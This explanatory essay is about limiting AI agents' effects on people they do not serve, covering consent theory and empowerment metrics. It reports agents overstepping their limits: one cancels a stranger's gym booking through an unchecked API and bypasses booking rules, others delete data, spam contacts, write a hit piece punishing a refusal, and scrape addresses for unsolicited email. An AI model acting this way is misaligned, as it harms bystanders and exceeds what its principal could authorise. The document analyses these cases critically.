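# Limiting How Far One AI Agent Can Influence Other Users and Systems

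## How an AI agent comes to affect people it does not work for

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by choosing and taking actions through tools, accounts or other software. People and companies now use agents to book appointments, buy goods, answer customers and write code. Much of that work happens on services that other people use too, so an agent acting for one person can change what someone else is able to do, believe or obtain. The person affected never chose the agent and may not know it exists. Setting limits is awkward because the person who instructs the agent is not the one who is harmed by what it does.

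### A place on a waitlist

In August 2026 ABC News, in Australia, reported a small case that illustrates most of the problem. A man the ABC called Andrew was using Anthropic's Claude through OpenClaw, open-source software that lets an AI model use websites, email, calendars and payment services. He found booking his morning gym classes a chore, so he had the agent do it. According to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, the agent found a way around the gym's booking restrictions and booked classes months ahead. Andrew, who was fourth on the waitlist for another class, then asked the agent whether it could move him up.

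The booking software's API, the interface through which other programs send it requests, did not check whether the person cancelling a reservation was the person who held it. The agent cancelled the place of the first customer on the waitlist, which moved Andrew from fourth to third. It told Andrew, "I tested this with the person in waitlist position #1." Andrew asked it to put the customer back, and it replied that it could not. The customer would have to rejoin the waitlist, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*. Andrew then had the agent report the flaw to the software provider.

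The story needs some caution because the published versions disagree on details. In Tom's Hardware, the agent only offered the early bookings, while in Information Age it made them. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* puts Andrew in first place, which the agent's own message contradicts. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) identifies the model as Opus 4.6 without giving a source, while OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Information Age that nobody had specified the model.

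More seriously, all these versions go back to the ABC's report, which appears to rest on Andrew's account and his chat with the agent. He works for a company that sells AI products, which made many readers suspicious. According to NDTV's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Booking System*, the software firm told the ABC that it did not discuss specific security matters. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, issued a notice a day later, but it took the facts from the ABC and added none (ASD, 2026).

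So the case illustrates the problem well, but it is poor evidence of how often such things happen. Better evidence is hard to find. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that public incident databases record harms only once they become public, and that organisations have reputational reasons not to disclose the rest. The Australian research organisation Gradient Institute prepared their study, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, for the federal government.

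### Principals, bystanders and counterparties

The vocabulary for cases like this comes partly from law and economics, where an agent acts on behalf of a principal. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) gives the examples of a corporate director acting for shareholders and an attorney acting for a client. An AI agent's *principal* is likewise the person or organisation it acts for, here Andrew. The duties that the paper takes from agency law, such as loyalty and keeping within one's authority, are owed chiefly to the principal and do much less to protect the customer who lost a place.

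That customer is a *bystander*, a person or organisation affected by an agent that does not act for them and whose use they never agreed to. The agent sent its requests to the gym's booking system, so the gym is a *counterparty*, a person, organisation or agent that an agent deals with directly. A counterparty can in principle refuse a request, or change its software so that the request fails. The customer at the head of the list could do neither, because the request that removed them went to somebody else's server.

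The booking system is a *shared setting*, meaning a platform, service, workspace or resource that several principals use and in which their interests can differ. A waitlist is an especially clear example because nobody moves up until somebody ahead drops out.

The lost place is what economists call an *externality*, a harm or benefit to someone who had no part in the decision that caused it. If the first customer vanished from the list, there was also a beneficial externality, because the people in second and third place moved up and gained as much as Andrew did. The early bookings, if the agent made them, harmed other members less visibly. Those members would find a class already full when the gym's rules finally allowed them to book it, and they would have no reason to suspect an agent.

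Reid and colleagues describe an agent as running a loop in which it plans, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. The loop is useful mostly because it lets the agent try a second route when the first fails. Nothing in the loop itself stops the agent when the next step would harm a stranger. In the gym case, testing the flaw meant exploiting it, because the test cancelled a real person's place.

A stop therefore has to come from the model's training, the user's instructions or the system on which the agent acts. Steinberger told Information Age that the latest models from the top laboratories "will usually reject such kinds of behaviour". That may be true, but "usually" allows for exceptions, and according to the same article, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had all just reported models breaking into outside systems during tests.

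### Access, reach and leverage

Someone who wants to limit an agent can work on three things. The first is *access*, meaning what the agent can read, change or trigger. Andrew's agent could cancel other people's reservations, though nobody had meant to give it that access.

An agent's *reach* is how many people and systems its actions can affect, directly or through copies, other agents and shared content. In the gym case, the agent affected the customer who was removed and a few people behind them on the list, but it could presumably have emptied the list because nothing checked cancellations.

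*Leverage* is an agent's means of changing what others choose, whether by argument, by false information or by bad consequences it can impose. Andrew's agent used no leverage and did not talk the customer into giving up the place.

In other cases, the problem is the agent's reach or its leverage. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) describes a problem of reach. Software engineer Chris Boyd deliberately gave his agent access to iMessage, and it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and also spammed random contacts. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* mentions another agent that wrote a hit piece about a programmer who had rejected its code. Publishing an article takes no special permission and may hurt only one person, but it gives the agent leverage by punishing someone for saying no.

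A limit on one of these may do nothing about the others. A cap on messages per hour would have spared Boyd's contacts, but the gym customer would still have lost their place. A proper check on cancellations would have prevented that loss, though it would not have helped the programmer.

### Why the user's approval does not settle the matter

Agents also harm the people they work for. Reid and colleagues cite an OpenClaw agent that deleted the emails of its own user, Meta's alignment director, and a Replit coding agent that deleted a production database. The people who suffered these failures had chosen the tool and had every reason to fix it or stop using it. Bystanders suffer the loss without having chosen the tool. Boyd's case involved both. He was the principal, and his contacts and, strictly speaking, his wife were bystanders.

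Deliberate misuse is a separate problem. When a user orders an agent to hurt someone, the user intends the harm, and the law has long dealt with people who intend harm. Andrew only asked a question about a waitlist. As IBTimes UK reads them, the Australian computer offences that might cover the removal all require proof that the person knew the access or the change was unauthorised. That would be hard to prove in Andrew's case.

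The agent moved its user up, as he wanted, but he had not asked for anyone to be removed, and he tried to reverse the removal. ASD therefore treats the case as *specification gaming*, in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves the objective but conflicts with what the user intended.

That diagnosis fits Andrew, but it depends on his decency. If he had kept the place without concern, the agent would have matched its user's wishes perfectly, and the customer would have been just as far from getting into the class. An agent's faithfulness to its principal therefore cannot by itself show that its effects on other people are acceptable.

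Much of the advice that followed has the same weakness of relying on the principal to protect bystanders. ASD recommends that a human review and approve an agent's actions, particularly where other users may be involved. In TechRadar's *I thought asking an AI agent to book a gym class was harmless*, a columnist now adds a line to every prompt telling the agent not to exploit vulnerabilities or alter another person's booking. Engadget's writer doubts that anyone should have to ask for a gym class "without hacking anything". Both precautions are sensible and take little effort, but the principal may not care about protecting bystanders, may not think of it, or may not understand what the agent is asking permission to do.

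### Three kinds of shared setting

How much anyone else can do depends on who governs the place where the agent acts. Reid and colleagues sort agent deployments by the minimum set of rules that binds any two agents in an interaction.

In the simplest arrangement, *singular governance*, one organisation governs every agent, as when a company runs its own help-desk and coding agents. Here a person setting limits can work through a single authority that is able to change any agent's permissions or shut it down. (Bystanders do not disappear: one employee's agent can still spoil a colleague's calendar.)

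Under *federated governance*, several organisations put agents into a shared environment under agreed rules. The participants may write the rules together, or a marketplace may set them. Each organisation can control only its own agents, so a limit meant for everyone has to be part of the rules or the shared infrastructure.

In *open environments*, no one governs the whole system. Someone setting limits can restrict their own agent and choose who it deals with, but has to assume that any other agent it meets may be hostile.

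Reid and colleagues wrote this scheme for interactions between agents where an organisation runs at least one of them, so it applies to the gym only by analogy, though the analogy is useful. The gym looked like a federated setting because members shared it under the gym's rules, but the software enforced neither the limit on early booking nor members' hold on their reservations. For an agent that could send requests directly to the API, the gym's system was close to an open environment. Reid and colleagues warn of a related mistake, in which a business that built a system for human customers may believe it governs every agent there until a customer brings their own.

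Such meetings already happen in ordinary places, according to evidence that Reid and colleagues gathered up to mid-2026. In January 2026, Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets some bank customers authorise an agent to pay and shows the merchant that an agent made the purchase. Contributors to OpenClaw use coding agents that work in parallel on the project's shared code. Scheduling agents encounter each other through shared calendars, mostly by accident, since few organisations yet connect their agents deliberately. A growing share of customer-service requests comes from agents acting for consumers. On Moltbook, a platform for agents, researchers documented 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions in posts that other agents would read.

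The firms that Reid and colleagues consulted tend to restrict their customer-facing agents tightly, because the firms risk their reputations and, in some industries, face regulators. Consumers face no such review, so anyone can install a broad, persistent agent at home and approve its use themselves. That is how an agent with only Andrew's permissions came to work on a gym's waitlist.

### The order of work

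Setting limits naturally starts with deciding which effects on others count, and many do not. If Andrew's agent had watched the booking page all night and taken a place as soon as it came free, another member would have missed out, but few people would say that member had a right to be asked first.

One candidate measure of the effects that count is *empowerment*, which is how much a person's or agent's own actions determine later states of the world. It is calculated in bits as mutual information, a statistical measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. *Bystander disempowerment* is how much lower a bystander's empowerment is under the agent's actual behavior than under a stated reference policy. For the gym customer, the obvious reference policy is to leave other people's reservations alone.

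It makes sense to choose the limits only after that. Some are old ideas from computer security and finance. *Least privilege* means giving a program only the permissions its current task requires, and only for as long as it needs them. A *quota* caps how much of a shared resource one party may use in a given time, and a *circuit breaker* automatically slows or stops activity when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. Such limits have to work even under a *Sybil attack*, in which one party poses as many independent ones to gain votes, quotas, reputation or apparent agreement. For example, a quota per account does little to limit someone with a thousand accounts.

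Somebody must also have the authority to impose the limits and be accountable for them. In the gym case, the candidates include Andrew, the gym, the firm that wrote the booking software, Anthropic and the developers of OpenClaw, and each could argue with some justification that another is responsible.

The last step is to respond when a limit fails, by noticing the breach, undoing it, and making amends to whoever it harmed. Andrew learned of the breach from the agent's message. He could not undo the removal, and IBTimes UK found no sign in the account that anyone told the customer why the place had disappeared.

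## Deciding which effects on others need their consent

Almost everything an agent does on a shared service affects someone else. If an agent had to ask everyone affected first, nobody would use one, and people don't hold each other to that standard either. Whoever sets the limits therefore needs a way to identify the effects that do require consent, and can decide most cases by asking four questions.

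1. Whom does the action affect? The list should include people who will never notice, such as members who simply find a class full.
2. What changes for each of them? It may be their accounts or property, the options open to them, their beliefs, or their incentives.
3. Would the principal have had the right to do this personally, by hand?
4. Did the other person agree, and to what exactly?

An agent usually does not need anyone else's consent for an action that leaves other people's property and accounts alone and that its principal had the right to do by hand. If the principal had no such right, the agent needs consent from whoever can give it. Cases are harder when the principal had the right to do something similar, under rules written without agents in mind.

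### Why delegation creates no new rights

The third question matters because a principal can pass on only the permissions they already have. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) quotes the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a standard summary of American agency law, which describes an agent's power as a power to affect the *principal's* legal relations. A gym member can let software cancel the member's own bookings but not a stranger's, because a stranger's booking is between the stranger and the gym.

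Delegation does not create new rights. If it did, two people with no right to enter a third person's house could each acquire one by hiring the other, and nobody's rights would protect them. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, add that a principal's authority "never supersedes the law". They are discussing malicious users, but good intentions don't expand a person's authority either.

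A "yes" to the third question is still not enough, because people cannot delegate every right they have. A student may sit an exam but may not send somebody else to sit it. (What happens when a user permits an agent and the platform refuses it is a question for a later section.)

### Five cases

An agent doesn't need other people's consent to book the last free slot in a class. The next person to look never held that slot, and the agent's principal could have booked it by hand. John Stuart Mill made the general point in *On Liberty* (1859), observing that whoever wins a competitive examination gains from other people's disappointment, and that society gives the losers no right to be spared that disappointment unless the winner used fraud, treachery or force.

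Outbidding someone is an easier case still, since everyone who enters an auction accepts that a higher bid will beat theirs. The losers may complain that the agent drove up the price. Economists call this a *pecuniary externality*, an effect that reaches people only through prices, and they don't usually see it as a reason to restrict a sale, because the seller gains what the buyer loses. The agent's user may be in more danger than the rival bidders. Riedl and Desai repeat a hypothetical in which an agent gets into a bidding war and pays far more than its user wanted.

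Just as clearly, an agent should not cancel a stranger's booking. The stranger held the place, the principal had no right to remove it, and nobody asked the stranger. The booking software accepted the request in the gym case, but that shows only that the cancellation was possible. The answer could change with a different principal. The gym may have the right to cancel a booking when a member hasn't paid, and an agent working for the gym could then do it.

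Reserving every good meeting room in advance is a harder case. An employee has a right to book a room for a meeting, but whether they may hold all the good rooms every Tuesday until Christmas depends on a rule the company probably never wrote, because people with other work to do wouldn't have taken the time to book them all. The answer to the third question therefore depends on whether we describe the act as "booking a room" or "holding all the rooms", and the procedure gives no way to choose.

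It helps to ask whether each room reservation is for a real meeting, and what would happen if every employee's agent did the same. Colleagues who find the rooms gone will tell their own agents to book earlier, and soon rooms that nobody is using will be booked for months ahead. The agent has changed everybody's incentives, which is easy to miss if one looks only at who lost which room.

The remaining case is the unsolicited email, which takes a little of the recipient's attention and affects nothing else they own. People are generally free to write to strangers, and an inbox exists partly so that strangers can write. But having an email address doesn't mean agreeing to every message that could arrive there. At the end of 2025, a group of AI agents unintentionally tested how people feel about this.

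### The AI Village emails

In AI Village, the non-profit Sage gives a group of AI agents computers, email accounts and a shared goal, and observes what they do. On 22 December 2025 the project's co-creator Adam Binksmith told ten agents to perform as many random acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week. An act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it, according to the project's own record, AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025).

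The agents mostly sent thank-you emails. On Christmas Day, an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 wrote to Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go. It got his address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub, which reveals the author's email. Pike published the message with an obscene reply to the people responsible and wrote, "I can't remember the last time I was this angry."

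The email is well documented. For *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, Willison (2025) extracted the agent's log from the project's website, and the log and Pike's copy have the same subject line and the same sending time to the minute. The rest of the story is less certain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote AI Digest's narrative of the week, which carries a warning about inaccuracies and seems to contain at least one. In the narrative, the agents find a complaint from Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, at 18:10 on Christmas Day. If the narrative uses Universal Time, as its other entries suggest, that is eighteen minutes before the agent emailed him, according to the log.

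In their complaints, Van Rossum wrote "Stop," and the developer Dan Abramov asked the agent to tell the whole village that spamming people is not a kindness. By Christmas Day the agents had counted 157 acts of kindness, but AI Digest mentions only one confirmed warm response, from a chair-caning business in Canada.

Willison objected that the experiment was wasting the time of people who had nothing to do with it. Binksmith replied that the staff had not thought much about the problem because the agents had not emailed many people until recently. The staff had now told the agents not to send unsolicited email. He thought the time wasted was "pretty minimal", but accepted that the staff should probably have made the change when the agents began emailing organisations for an earlier goal about reducing poverty. Willison quotes the project's own November report that Claude agents had sent about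 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most contained errors, though luckily most went to addresses the agents had made up. Gizmodo reported, with some sarcasm, that Binksmith also defended the experiment as a whole.

The project later adopted a stricter rule. Agents must now request approval before contacting people, and staff approve a message only if it should provide "substantial value" to the recipient, according to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*.

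The four questions do not show that anyone here did wrong. Binksmith could have thanked Pike himself, and the email changed nothing in Pike's accounts. Pike had not agreed to it, but people rarely agree in advance to a first email. Yet several recipients plainly felt mistreated. Whether they were right depends on what is wrong with affecting people without their consent.

### Harm

Mill held that society may restrict what a person does, against that person's will, only to prevent harm to others. He was explaining when coercion is justified, so an account of control without consent needs two more premises. The first is that harm, in the relevant sense, damages an interest that the person harmed is entitled to have protected. (Otherwise the losers in the examination would have a complaint.) The second is that the agent's action damages such an interest and the person harmed never accepted the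 risk. Both premises hold when somebody loses a booked place, so a limit on the agent is justified.

The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein attacked this approach in *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006) with the example of a man who enters your house while you are out, naps in your bed and leaves no trace. You are no worse off, but he has surely wronged you. An agent could do much the same by reading a stranger's calendar without changing anything.

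A defender of Mill can reply that people have an interest in security, which would suffer if harmless intrusion became common, because everyone would have to guard their calendars. This reply correctly concludes that the intrusion is wrong, and the danger is real with software that may keep or pass on what it reads. But it explains the wrong by its effects on people in general, when the person whose calendar was read seems to be the one with the complaint.

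### Domination

Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) starts from a different idea of freedom, in which a slave whose kind master never gives an order is still unfree, because the master could give one at any time and the slave could not prevent it. The same argument can be applied to AI agents.

1. A person is unfree to the extent that someone else can interfere in their choices at will, whether or not they ever do.
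2. An agent that can cancel any member's reservation, with nothing to stop it, gives its user that kind of power over every other member.
3. So the other members have less freedom from the day the user installs the agent, even if it never cancels anything.

Pettit wrote about the power of people and groups, so the power here is best attributed to the user or to the company that runs the agent, rather than to the software.

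Thomas Simpson argued in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) that such power is everywhere, because enough people could always band together and overpower anyone, so on Pettit's view nobody could ever be free. The usual reply is that domination comes in degrees, and that laws and institutions can prevent or deter interference well enough for people to live without fear of it. I think this reply is stronger for agents than for crowds, since a server can refuse a cancellation from anyone but the holder of the booking. However, Pettit's account gives little help in ranking dangers. Someone with time to close only three gaps still has to estimate how likely each gap is to cause harm and how serious that harm would be.

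AI Village's remedy is enough if the worry is harm, since the emails stopped. But an instruction is a weak check against domination, because the agents still have computers on the open internet. Willison first thought that the staff should simply cut off the agents' email accounts, then realised that an agent could sign up for free webmail elsewhere.

### Boundaries

The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch gives a third account. *«Boundaries», Part 1* (Critch, 2022) describes a boundary as a layer that physically or cognitively separates a living system from its surroundings, and whose existence is not just a matter of that system's opinion. His examples include skin, a garden fence, a firewall and a national border. *Acausal normalcy* (Critch, 2023) defines respecting a boundary as approaching it in ways that depend on the consent of whoever is on the other side. Examples of such norms are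 "Get my consent before entering my home" and that one company should not have free access to another's bank account.

Critch argues from bargaining theory that boundaries deserve special weight. The deal two people reach depends on what each falls back on if the talks fail, which theorists call the *disagreement point*. That fallback is stable only if something protects it from the other party. For many people, the protection is a home they can return to. If bargaining needs protected fallbacks and boundaries provide them, that is a reason to treat boundaries as a default that holds until someone consents to a change.

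Suppose two people are dividing 100 dollars and get nothing if they fail to agree. John Nash proposed choosing the division that maximises the product of the two people's gains over their fallbacks, which here gives them 50 dollars each (assuming each values every dollar equally). Now suppose one of them has an agent that can take 40 dollars from the other's account if the talks fail. The first person's fallback rises to 40 and the other's drops to −40. If x is the first person's share, the product is now (x − 40)(100 − x + 40), which is largest at x = 90. The second person gets 10 dollars instead of 50, even though the agent has taken nothing from the account. Pettit could use the same example.

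It is hard to say where the boundaries are. A commenter on Critch's post remarked that boundaries need holes to be useful, and an inbox is one such hole. Meeting rooms raise the opposite problem, since they lie inside nobody's boundary. A reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* also found few compelling mathematical models behind the idea of boundaries. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* lists at least one attempt, a post from October 2022, so the reviewer presumably did not find it compelling.

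Critch's post partly answers this with three tests, applied in order. The first is whether a physical boundary already exists. If not, the second is whether a social convention protects one. If there is no convention, the third is whether the parties would have agreed to one before they knew which side they would be on. The third test handles the meeting rooms fairly well, because few employees would vote for a rule that gives every room to the first person with an agent. It helps less with email, because people who didn't know whether they would be sending or receiving would probably allow some emails from strangers but might well disagree about how many.

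### What restricting the agent costs

The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that when one party's activity harms another, the problem is reciprocal, because preventing that harm would harm the first party. In one of his examples, an English doctor built a consulting room against a confectioner's kitchen, and the noise of the confectioner's machinery harmed the doctor. Stopping the machinery would have harmed the confectioner, and there would have been no dispute if either had worked somewhere else. Coase concluded that the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm. He therefore rejected the picture used so far, in which the user causes a problem and everyone else is a victim of it.

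Restricting an agent also disadvantages its user. Suppose holding five meeting rooms is worth 20 dollars a week to one employee and costs colleagues 100 dollars a week in wasted time. If bargaining were free, the rooms would be released no matter who had the right to them, and the right would affect only whether the colleagues had to pay. If the employee had the right, the colleagues would pay up to 100 dollars for it, and the employee would accept anything above 20. If the colleagues had the right, they would keep it, because they would want at least 100 dollars for it and the employee would pay at most 20.

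To bargain, the colleagues would have to find out why the rooms are always full, find each other and agree on who pays what, all for a gain of at most 80 dollars. They will probably just complain, and the rooms will stay with whoever the default rule favours.

The default limits should usually favour bystanders, because they are the least able to bargain. The choice should also account for the burden on users, since two limits can protect bystanders about equally but burden users very differently. For example, a rule that releases any room still empty ten minutes into its booking causes an honest user almost no inconvenience, while a ban on automatic booking inconveniences every user, including those whose agents book one room for one meeting.

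Agents might make some bargains practical by reducing the effort of negotiating them. For example, an agent could offer the person at the head of a waitlist ten dollars to swap places, so that its user gets the spot with that person's consent instead of wronging them. But the offer is itself an unsolicited message, which limits this solution.

It makes sense to weigh each side's losses only where rights are unclear, as with the rooms and the emails. A user barred from cancelling a stranger's booking loses a better place in the queue, and if losses alone decided the matter, a user who wanted the class badly enough would be allowed to cancel it. Mill, Pettit and Critch all offer reasons to give that loss no weight, because the place was never the user's to take.

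### Whether a platform's terms count as consent

A user might argue that the bystanders already consented by accepting the platform's terms. This is a good argument in the case of the auction, because the bidders joined a contest whose rules they could understand, and being outbid is an ordinary result of those rules.

In most other cases it is weaker. A member who accepts a gym's terms is agreeing with the gym, and whether this gives other members any permission depends on the terms. Even read generously, the agreement covers only what the rules allow, so it cannot cover removing somebody's booking. An ordinary member who reads that "automated tools" are permitted is unlikely to realize that other people's software may watch the page all night. And a person who needs the service for work or medical care cannot easily refuse its terms, so accepting them is poor evidence of willingness.

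Anyone relying on the terms as consent should therefore be able to point to the part that describes this kind of act by other users' agents, and to a realistic way to refuse it. Without both, the terms show at most that the platform may allow the act.

Terms also don't cover people who never joined. Pike had no agreement with AI Village, but the email ended with a notice that all conversations with the AI system are published online by default. The notice was better than none, but receiving it didn't mean Pike agreed to it. Pike had not asked for the conversation, and the default applied even to a reply asking the agent to stop.

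Consent also depends on knowing whom one is dealing with. In agency law, it matters whether third parties know about the principal, because they need to decide whether to deal with that person. Riedl and Desai say computer scientists have mostly neglected this. The email to Pike named the project but gave "Claude Opus 4.5" as the sender. Willison saw comments from people outraged at Anthropic, which had no part in the experiment.

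### Speed and volume

Most people would find it charming if a retired programmer spent the Christmas holidays writing to thank heroes of the field. Can the same act become objectionable because software does it faster or more often?

An effect that is minor for each person can still need consent, and the simplest reason is that small effects add up. An email that takes one minute to read and delete takes ten thousand recipients about 167 hours in total. The objection is that nobody experiences the total, since the email to van Rossum took none of Pike's time.

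But the recipients share the channel. The novelist Robin Sloan, writing about AI-generated promotional messages, accepts cold emails that are sincerely personal or sincerely impersonal. He objects that simulated ones raise the "noise floor", making it harder for honest strangers to be heard. On that view, each message slightly harms everyone who uses email, including people who never receive one. The practice also occurs outside AI Village. Tom's Guide's *This isn’t a Turing test scenario* describes several cases of AI agents writing to the researchers who study them.

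Limits on agents can also be justified without adding up the burdens they place on others. Many rules work only because the thing they permit is tedious. First come, first served works tolerably for gym classes when everyone has to remember to book and get up early. Once some members have software that checks the page every second, the places go to whoever has the fastest software. If people would not have accepted a rule had the act it permits taken no effort, a limit that slows agents to roughly human pace can be fair even though no single act was wrong.

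The effort behind a thank-you note is part of its value to the recipient. A letter shows that somebody thought the recipient was worth an hour of their time, which an automatic message can't show. Willison similarly wrote that thank-you notes from AI systems can't possibly feel meaningful.

According to the log, the AI Village agents emailed Anders Hejlsberg, van Rossum and Pike at 10:14, 10:28 and 10:43, a pace any person could match. The volume came from several agents sending emails in parallel, day after day, with nothing else to do. A speed limit set at human pace would have let the email to Pike through.

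The agents could send messages without any effort or expense that would make someone ask whether each message was worth sending. Willison proposes that only a human should decide to take up a stranger's time. Taken literally, that would stop an agent from asking a shop whether it has a coat in stock, which seems too strict. The Village's later rule is more practical, because it makes the staff spend some of their own time on each message. But the staff still judge the message's value on the recipient's behalf, and they may misjudge it, as they did before Christmas.

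That rule exempts two kinds of contact from approval. Agents may answer people who wrote to them first, which is reasonable because those people started the conversation. Agents may also contact AI systems outside the Village. This exemption is harder to defend, because an outside agent may have its own principal, who pays for the time it spends answering and never agreed to the conversation.

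## Measuring the control an agent takes from others, and training it to take less

People need to know how large an agent's effects on others are, as well as which effects need consent. This lets them choose between two agents or check whether a new version treats strangers worse than the old one. These effects are usually measured in money, but a gym member who drops off a waitlist may lose control over something without losing any money. Some researchers therefore measure the lost control directly, and a few have trained simulated agents to cause less of it. The companies that sell agents have published rules of conduct for their models, and the evidence from 2026 on whether models follow them is mixed.

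### Empowerment in bits

Suppose Priya wants to hold a workshop in her office's only large room and can request it for Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday. The room is free all week, so she gets whichever day she requests. If the four requests are equally likely, identifying hers takes two yes-or-no questions, and anyone who knows the day of the workshop can answer both, so her empowerment is 2 bits.

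Now a colleague's AI assistant books the room for Tuesday and Thursday. The booking software moves any request for a taken day to the day before, so Priya gets a Monday workshop whether she requests Monday or Tuesday, and a Wednesday workshop whether she requests Wednesday or Thursday. Her four possible requests lead to only two different days, so her empowerment has fallen from 2 bits to 1, although nobody cancelled a booking of hers or touched anything she owns.

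The general formula for this mutual information is

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

where A is the person's action, S is the later state of the world, and H is entropy, the amount of uncertainty in bits. H(S) is the uncertainty about the outcome before anyone knows what Priya did, and H(S | A) is what remains once they know. In the first case the formula gives 2 − 0 = 2 bits, and in the second 1 − 0 = 1 bit. The subtraction matters because variety is not the same as control. If the software ignored requests and drew one of the four days by lot, the outcome would be just as uncertain as in the first case, but knowing Priya's request would not reduce the uncertainty at all. Her empowerment would be 2 − 2 = 0 bits.

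Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 and defined it using the action probabilities that make the mutual information largest. The experiments described below treat all actions as equally likely, which is easier to compute but can give a lower figure. If three of Priya's requests led to Monday and one led to Thursday, equal probabilities would give about 0.81 bits and the best probabilities would give 1 bit.

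The measure appeals to people who build assistants because it doesn't require knowing what the user wants. Du and colleagues (2020) rewarded an assistant for raising a person's empowerment and found that in some cases this worked better than trying to infer the person's goal. An assistant that keeps options open can help someone who hasn't said which one they need. This approach becomes difficult when a second person relies on the same options.

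### How much a bystander loses

Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, took up that difficulty. In the version they revised in 2026, they define bystander disempowerment as a difference between two policies, a policy being a rule for choosing actions:

D = J(reference policy) − J(actual policy)

J is the bystander's expected empowerment at each step, added up over a whole run, with later steps counting slightly less. If D is positive, the assistant has disempowered the bystander. The sum distinguishes an assistant that briefly blocks a corridor from one that stays there. With the discount factor of 0.99 the researchers used in training, a loss of 1 bit at only the first step counts as 1, while the same loss at each of the first 50 steps counts as about 39.5.

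Their theorem gives a condition under which D must be positive. Call an action a *trade-off* if, compared with the reference policy, it raises the user's long-run empowerment by at least some fixed amount and lowers the bystander's by at least δ. Let η be how much more often the assistant takes such actions than the reference policy would, again added up over the run. Finally, let ε be a ceiling on whatever control the assistant gives back to the bystander by other means. Then

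if ηδ > ε, D ≥ ηδ − ε > 0.

For example, suppose an assistant makes four more trade-offs than the reference policy would, each taking at least half a bit from the bystander, and gives back at most 1.5 bits in other ways. The bystander loses at least 4 × 0.5 − 1.5 = 0.5 bits overall.

The theorem follows almost directly from assuming the ceiling ε. The loss δ already includes effects that last into the future, so adding it up over successive steps can count the same loss several times, and ε has to be large enough to allow for this repeated counting. The user's gain also plays no part in the proof. The theorem is still a useful warning against judging the danger from the environment alone. In a building full of doors that an assistant could block, people lose control only if the assistant blocks those doors more than the reference policy would.

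### Disempower-Grid

To see how often this happens, Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of simulated environments. Each is a 5-by-5 grid with walls and movable boxes, where a simulated user and bystander each try to reach their own goal. Both follow a fixed route-finding program. A generator produces random layouts but places the user where boxes can trap them and ensures both goals are reachable.

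The researchers trained the assistant with two objectives by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards by trial and error. One objective rewarded the assistant for raising the user's empowerment, and the other for inferring the user's goal and acting on it. Neither included the bystander's empowerment, which the researchers calculated afterwards and compared with what the bystander would have had beside an assistant that acted at random. They also varied what the assistant could do, using 100 layouts for each level of ability. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

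| What the assistant can do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained on the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The paper's headline range of 27 to 96% covers these eight combinations. It does not measure how often agents disempower people in real offices or gyms, since the researchers chose the grid, the abilities and the kind of layout.

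The gap between the objectives is small enough to be chance in the first two rows of the table but not in the last two, where the layouts are the same but the assistant can do more. The choice of objective therefore matters more when the assistant can do more. Greater ability sometimes helped. Under the empowerment objective, letting the assistant move boxes from anywhere reduced the rate from 56% to 31%, perhaps because it then had more ways to help the user without getting in anyone's way.

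The researchers suggest that the goal-inferring assistant freezes the bystander because it treats the bystander's movements as noise that interferes with the user's goal. The other assistant assumes the bystander moves at random when it calculates the user's empowerment, so it has already accounted for those movements and has less reason to stop them.

The losses can also look ordinary in the samples they examined. One assistant that could only push boxes pushed them towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. Another built a narrow gap out of boxes and stayed in it until the user needed to pass. In a third case, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the assistant left it there because moving it never helped the user.

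### What the number depends on

That last case shows how much the result depends on the reference policy. The assistant did nothing to the trapped bystander, but the measure counts a loss because an assistant moving boxes at random would sometimes have freed them. There would be no loss if the reference were an assistant that did nothing. The random reference may also make the assistants in the bottom row look better, since a random assistant that can freeze people will presumably sometimes do so, which lowers the baseline.

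The same problem arises with Priya. Her colleague's assistant took 1 bit of control from her compared with an assistant that makes no bookings, but took none compared with the colleague booking the same two days by hand. The second comparison fits the rule that people may delegate only what they could rightly do themselves, but it requires knowing how many rooms a person would really have booked, which was also the difficulty with the meeting rooms.

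A person's control is difficult to estimate outside a small grid. The researchers tried each possible first action many times, let everyone move at random for the rest of a three-step horizon, and recorded which square the person ended up on. A real gym has no agreed list of outcomes. Counting each treadmill as a separate outcome would make the members look far more powerful than counting only whether they got into a class. Losing 1 bit of choice over the colour of a towel would also count the same as losing 1 bit over the date of an operation, unless somebody decides which outcomes matter. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) estimated empowerment from the text of language-model agents' interactions, but they estimated the agent's own control, not that of the people around it.

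Real bystanders also adapt. The simulated one keeps trying to reach a blocked goal, while a person might ask the assistant's owner to move it, or get an assistant of their own. Adapting might reduce the loss, or it might hide the loss, because someone who gives up on the large room no longer makes requests that the software can move.

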